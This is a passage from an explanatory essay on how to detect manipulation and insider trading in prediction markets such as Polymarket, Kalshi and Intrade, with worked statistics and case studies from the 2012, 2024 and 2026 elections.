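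The left-hand side is the expected sum of the squared changes in the forecast. The right-hand side is the initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains at the end. Uncertainty here is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The two sides are equal because an honest forecast has no predictable drift. For example, if a forecast of 50% is equally likely to move to 40% or 60%, either move adds 0.01 to the sum and lowers the uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.24.

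If a contract starts at 50 cents and its price moves only on information, the squared price changes, measured in dollars, should add up to 0.25 on average by the time it settles. Each swing to 60 cents and back adds 0.02 but leaves the outcome as uncertain as before. Twelve such swings add 0.24, and settlement from 50 cents adds another 0.25, so the total is almost twice the expected amount.

The budget is an average, so an unmanipulated price can exceed it in any one market. Counting swings gives a tighter limit. A price without drift that starts at 50 cents has at most a five-in-six chance of reaching 60 before it falls to zero. From 60, it has at most a four-in-five chance of returning to 50 before it rises to a dollar. The chance of completing a swing from 50 to 60 and back is therefore at most two in three, and the chance of completing eight is at most 4%.

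Excess movement shows that something is wrong with the price, but not that anyone manipulated it. Augenblick and Rabin connect their measures to four common psychological biases, and traders who overreact to every poll can push movement over the budget without any manipulation. Price reporting can also create false movement. If the last trade price alternates between a buyer's offer of 49 cents and a seller's offer of 51, each trade adds 0.0004 to the measured movement, and 625 trades use up the budget even though nobody has changed their mind. Using the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers avoids this.

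The test is least effective at detecting someone who pushes the price once and meets no resistance. A move from 50 cents to 60 adds 0.01 to the sum of squared price changes and lowers the measured uncertainty by 0.01, as it would if real news had caused it. Any difference appears only at settlement. If the right probability is still 50%, the final move adds an average of 0.26, compared with 0.24 if 60% is right. But in a single market the final move adds either 0.16 or 0.36, and both are quite possible after an honest price of 60 cents. If the push also made the event more likely, the average difference shrinks or disappears.

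### Comparing the price with other forecasts

Before a market settles, an observer can compare its price with polls, statistical models and other exchanges. In October 2024, this comparison made Polymarket look suspicious. Trump and Harris had been about level there at the start of the month. *Casele de pariuri prezic victoria lui Trump* (Vlădescu, 2024), which summarises a *New Yorker* article, reports that by the 24th Trump stood at 64% on Polymarket, 60% on Kalshi and 58% on PredictIt. He later reached 66.7% on Polymarket, while polls were nearly even and most election models gave him close to a 50% chance. *Is Election Betting Bad for Democracy?* (Lehman, 2024) reports that bets from four accounts had driven Trump's lead, and that Polymarket said all four belonged to one French trader.

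Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, responded to suspicions of an influence campaign by saying that anyone who thought Harris contracts were too cheap could buy them. That was only partly true, since Americans could not legally use the site, as NPR's *Americans bet $100 million on Trump v. Harris, but at what cost?* (2024) noted. The law therefore excluded many of the people most likely to know whether the contracts were mispriced.

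Comparing the market price with outside forecasts works only if those forecasts already include whatever the trader knows, so it can't account for private evidence, such as the polls this trader had commissioned. The more valuable a trader's private evidence is, the further it is likely to move the price from everyone else's forecast.

Agreement between exchanges is also hard to interpret. Trump's price was above 50% on all three, which could mean that their traders had seen the same news or that traders on the smaller exchanges had copied Polymarket. Trump's victory is weak evidence about which forecast was better, because he was only about a third more likely to win if 66% was right than if 50% was.

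### Trades at suspicious moments

A manipulator is likely to trade when a push has the most effect, such as in the last seconds of a close Bitcoin contest. An election price has no such moment, but publishing it at a set time can create one. If a broadcaster shows a price at six every evening, it can compare trading in the ten minutes before six with trading in the ten minutes after. Repeated purchases just before six whose effect on the price soon fades would be hard to explain as a response to news, unless something else happens at six.

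Timing is much less useful when the important moment is the arrival of news, because people with advance knowledge will trade then too. In autumn 2026, researchers at Vanderbilt University pointed out large bets that a trader had placed before the *New York Times* and Siena published polls of Senate races. The Block's *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (2026) describes the *Times* report on these bets and adds its own analysis of the trader's accounts.

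The trader bet $191,277 on Polymarket that Pete Ricketts, a Republican, would keep his seat in Nebraska, placing most of it on 31 October, about an hour before a poll put Ricketts six points ahead. The same account bet $622,608 on a Democratic victory in Michigan, and a poll published the next evening put the Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, ahead by 11. Both bets won. Brett Goldstein, who co-leads Vanderbilt's prediction-market research, told the *Times* that it was hard to dismiss the circumstances as random and that the trades needed more investigation.

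The Block found several facts that fit this suspicion poorly. The trader held every contract until election day instead of selling after the polls, and had bet on Michigan while the pollsters were still interviewing voters there. The release that included Michigan moved prices most in Kansas, where the Democrat's chance rose from about 52.5% to 60.5% within half an hour, but the trader had no bet there. The Kansas market was much smaller, though, and might not have absorbed such large bets. Trading before dawn was also normal for this trader, whose linked accounts had been busiest at 3 a.m. New York time over the previous two years.

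The size of the profits also helps. The trader made about $181,000 in Michigan on a stake of $622,608, so each contract cost about 77.5 cents on average. After the poll, the Democrat's price rose from about 74.5 cents to 79.5. Selling at 79.5 would have earned about $16,000, less than a tenth of the profit from waiting for the result. The bet makes more sense as a prediction of the election than of the poll's effect on prices. But someone who had seen the poll's 11-point lead in advance would have had good reason to hold the contracts until the election.

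The purchase looks like manipulation under the reversal test, because a day and a half later the contract traded below the price the trader had paid. But a large order placed at night can produce that pattern whatever the buyer intends.

The economist Rajiv Sethi, who reviewed The Block's findings, thought these were bets on the election result, perhaps informed by private surveys but not by the *Times*/Siena polls. Polymarket was conducting its own investigation. The *Times*, the researchers and The Block's experts all allowed for more than one explanation. They disagreed about whether the trader had inside information, not about whether the trader wanted to mislead people who read the price.

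### Following the money in one account

Someone who buys contracts for more than they are worth should lose money over time, and someone with good information should make money. Testing this requires records of who made each trade. Rothschild and Sethi (2016), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, obtained such records for Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential winner. The records covered 6,300 accounts over two years and showed each account's profit, how long it held contracts and how aggressively it traded.

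Just after the 2012 presidential election, Sethi (2012) wrote that observers were too quick to allege manipulation when prices moved unusually. He also warned that the temptation to manipulate was strong, because moving a price for a few hours cost little compared with political advertising. Account records later gave him and Rothschild a more definite reason to suspect manipulation. In the period they examined, one trader placed a third of all the money bet on Romney and lost almost 4 million dollars, as PBS reported.

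Rothschild and Sethi considered three explanations, according to Business Insider. The trader may have believed Romney was underpriced, wanted to distort the price, or been protecting an investment elsewhere. For example, a company that expected to lose business under a Romney presidency could have bought his contracts as insurance. They reached no definitive conclusion but leaned towards distortion. In another version of the study, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) described "a sustained and modestly successful attempt at manipulation by a well-funded trader" but still found the market's forecasts highly accurate.

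The loss alone doesn't show which explanation is right, since anyone who bet heavily on Romney lost, whatever their motive. A trader who pays 60 cents for a contract worth 50 cents still wins half the time. An 80% chance of showing that he overpaid would require about 190 independent bets of that kind, and a campaign that cares about one presidential race makes only one. Checking for losses also fails when the trader can change the outcome, since the suspected manipulators in the Bitcoin market made money.

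How someone buys is also evidence of whether they are trying to manipulate the price. A person who thinks a contract is cheap usually wants to keep it cheap while buying, so she offers a low price and waits, or splits her order into smaller ones. A person who wants others to notice the price may buy everything on offer at once. But a trader who fears that news will break within the hour also buys at once, and pays the same higher prices for doing so.

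### Circular trades and linked accounts

Some manipulators work together or trade with themselves. In a wash trade, the same person is on both sides, so contracts are traded but nobody's position changes. This can make a market look busy, which matters if broadcasters report only busy markets.

In October 2024, the research firm Chaos Labs estimated that wash trades made up about a third of the volume in Polymarket's presidential market. CryptoPotato's *Polymarket Election Betting Rife With Wash Trading* (2024) describes the firm's method. Chaos Labs selected high-volume accounts, removed those that seemed to be doing ordinary business such as making markets, and compared the remaining accounts' purchases with their sales and their holdings with their volume. An account that buys 10,000 contracts, sells 9,900 and ends the day with 100 is suspicious by this measure.

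A dealer who profits from the difference between buying and selling prices would have the same record, so the result depends on how well the firm removed dealers. The test also measures false volume rather than false prices, and people may inflate volume for reasons unrelated to the forecast, such as hoping for a reward for active users. It misses a group like the Berlin party's members, who would all have made the same bet from separate accounts and kept their contracts.

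Linked accounts are also weak evidence of bad intent, because a trader may have an honest reason to use them: hiding the size of an order to get a good price. The French trader used several accounts, and observers who treated them as separate people would have mistaken his bets for independent confidence in Trump.

### Screens that look for informed trading

Researchers have recently searched millions of Polymarket trades by computer, but mostly for people trading on inside information. A screen for informed trading does not test for manipulation.

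In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) examined more than 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each account-market pair on five signals: the bet's size relative to other people's bets, its size relative to the same trader's other bets, its profitability, how close to the event it was placed, and how consistently the trader bet in one direction. In one of their examples, an account made about $553,000 after placing its first trade 71 minutes before news broke of the US and Israeli strike on Iran, when market prices implied a 17% chance of a strike.

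The 210,718 flagged combinations won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million. That win rate is more than 60 standard deviations above what chance would produce. However, profitability was one of the signals used to flag them, so the group would have won unusually often even if everyone had been guessing. How far the comparison with chance corrects for this depends on whether the random data went through the same selection. The average profit was about $680 per combination, so most of the flagged bets made far less than the one on Iran.

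In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts calls the method "just a statistical screen". He counts people who built county-by-county models of the 2024 election as informed traders because nobody else had their results, and prediction markets are supposed to encourage that kind of work.

A price manipulator might match four of the five signals with a large, one-sided and well-timed bet but miss the fifth, profit, by losing money. The screen would therefore tend to miss a campaign that lost a million dollars betting on its own candidate and flag a careful analyst who won. It would do better at catching event manipulators, who profit from what they bring about, but it couldn't distinguish them from people who merely knew what was coming.

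Because profits are known only after settlement, the screen can't warn anyone while a market is open. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, sets out a system meant to do so. It relies on records of past markets, which he labels with an "information leakage score", the share of the total price move that happened before the news was public:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{p_{\text{news}}-p_{\text{open}}}{p_{\text{final}}-p_{\text{open}}}$$

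If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 50 just before the news and settles at a dollar, the score is 30/80, or about 38%. The score is unreliable when the opening price is already near the outcome. A contract that opens at 95 cents and drifts to 99 before it settles at a dollar scores 80%, even though its price barely moved. A leak can also produce the same score as a manipulator's push that happened to be in the right direction.

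Nechepurenko's pilot study of 725 markets produced mostly negative results. He needed to know when the news became public. When he estimated this from the time of settlement, the scores didn't separate these markets from a comparison group. He concluded that prices alone aren't enough and that the system also needs information about accounts, such as their age, earlier trading and sources of money.

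He also found that nearly all the known cases of suspected insider trading were bets on whether something would happen by a certain date, which the original score didn't cover. The price of such a contract should fall as the date approaches and nothing happens. If the chance of the event is 30% over 30 days and the daily risk is constant, the chance after 15 uneventful days should be about 16%. A price that stays at 30 cents has risen relative to what it should be, and his extended score compares prices with a baseline that falls over time in this way.

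### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good test produces many false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of large price moves are manipulative, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest moves. Among 1,000 large moves, it flags 24 of the 30 manipulative ones and about 49 of the 970 honest ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are false. That share would be much lower if manipulation were more common.

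| Share of large moves that are manipulative | Manipulative moves flagged, per 1,000 | Honest moves flagged, per 1,000 | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | About 50 | 86% |
| 3% | 24 | About 49 | 67% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 36% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because undetected manipulation is missing from the records. Informed trading may be even rarer when measured by accounts instead of price moves. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study that identified 1,950 of 1.72 million accounts as possible traders on non-public information. If exactly 1,950 accounts had traded on such information, the test above would catch 1,560 of them and wrongly flag about 86,000 others.

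A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, both tests would flag about 19 manipulative moves and 2 or 3 honest ones out of the original 1,000, so nearly nine in ten of the moves flagged twice would be manipulative. But tests of manipulation often make the same mistakes. A wealthy person who places an honest bet in one large order at night may move the price away from other forecasts, cause a partial reversal and appear in a list of unusual bets.

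An exchange's response to a flag should depend on these odds. *When Predictions Become News* suggests that exchanges pause trading briefly after a sharp, unexplained price move and reopen with an auction. The pause delays honest traders by a few minutes, so it may be acceptable even if two in three flags are false alarms. An exchange would need much better evidence to freeze a trader's winnings or name them publicly.

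### Disguise, and what names can add

Manipulators can also study the tests and imitate well-informed traders, as in Huang and Shoham's model. In a real market, a manipulator can look informed by using an old account, buying shortly before a scheduled poll, moving the price to a plausible level and holding his contracts until settlement. A long record of profits is harder to fake, but he may not need one if he cares about only one election.

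People with inside information, by contrast, have reason to look like ordinary traders. ForkLog reports that nine Polymarket accounts made more than $2.4 million, almost entirely by betting on US military operations, and were right 98% of the time. The head of Bubblemaps, a blockchain-analysis firm, says the accounts also placed small losing bets to avoid attention. The differences the tests rely on shrink as insiders copy ordinary traders and manipulators copy insiders.

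Investigators who know traders' names can find out whether several accounts have one owner, whether the owner works for a campaign, or whether he has a large investment elsewhere that the contracts would protect. Traders can't easily change this evidence by trading differently. Intrade disclosed no identities to Rothschild and Sethi, so they could not check these things for the Romney trader. Mitts says that a personal email address made the soldier who bet on Maduro's capture easy to trace. On insider trading, *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) likewise says that no statistical method can establish whether a particular person had non-public information.

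Even when an exchange verifies its users' names, it may not be able to tell who was behind a bet, as the fake polls of August 2026 showed. After the *Los Angeles Times* exposed one of them, many people assumed that their creator, Rahil Prakash, had wanted to move betting prices. He called the polls a social experiment and denied placing any related bets. Kalshi could check his account, and a source close to Polymarket said he didn't seem to have one on its American app, which verifies its users. Polymarket's larger overseas site lets people trade anonymously, and the company was still looking there. A search for his name also couldn't rule out a bet by a friend.

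Investigators who learn a trader's name still have to establish what the trader believed. In the Senate case, they could ask whether the trader was connected to the people who ran the *Times*/Siena polls, and whether any private survey predated the bets.
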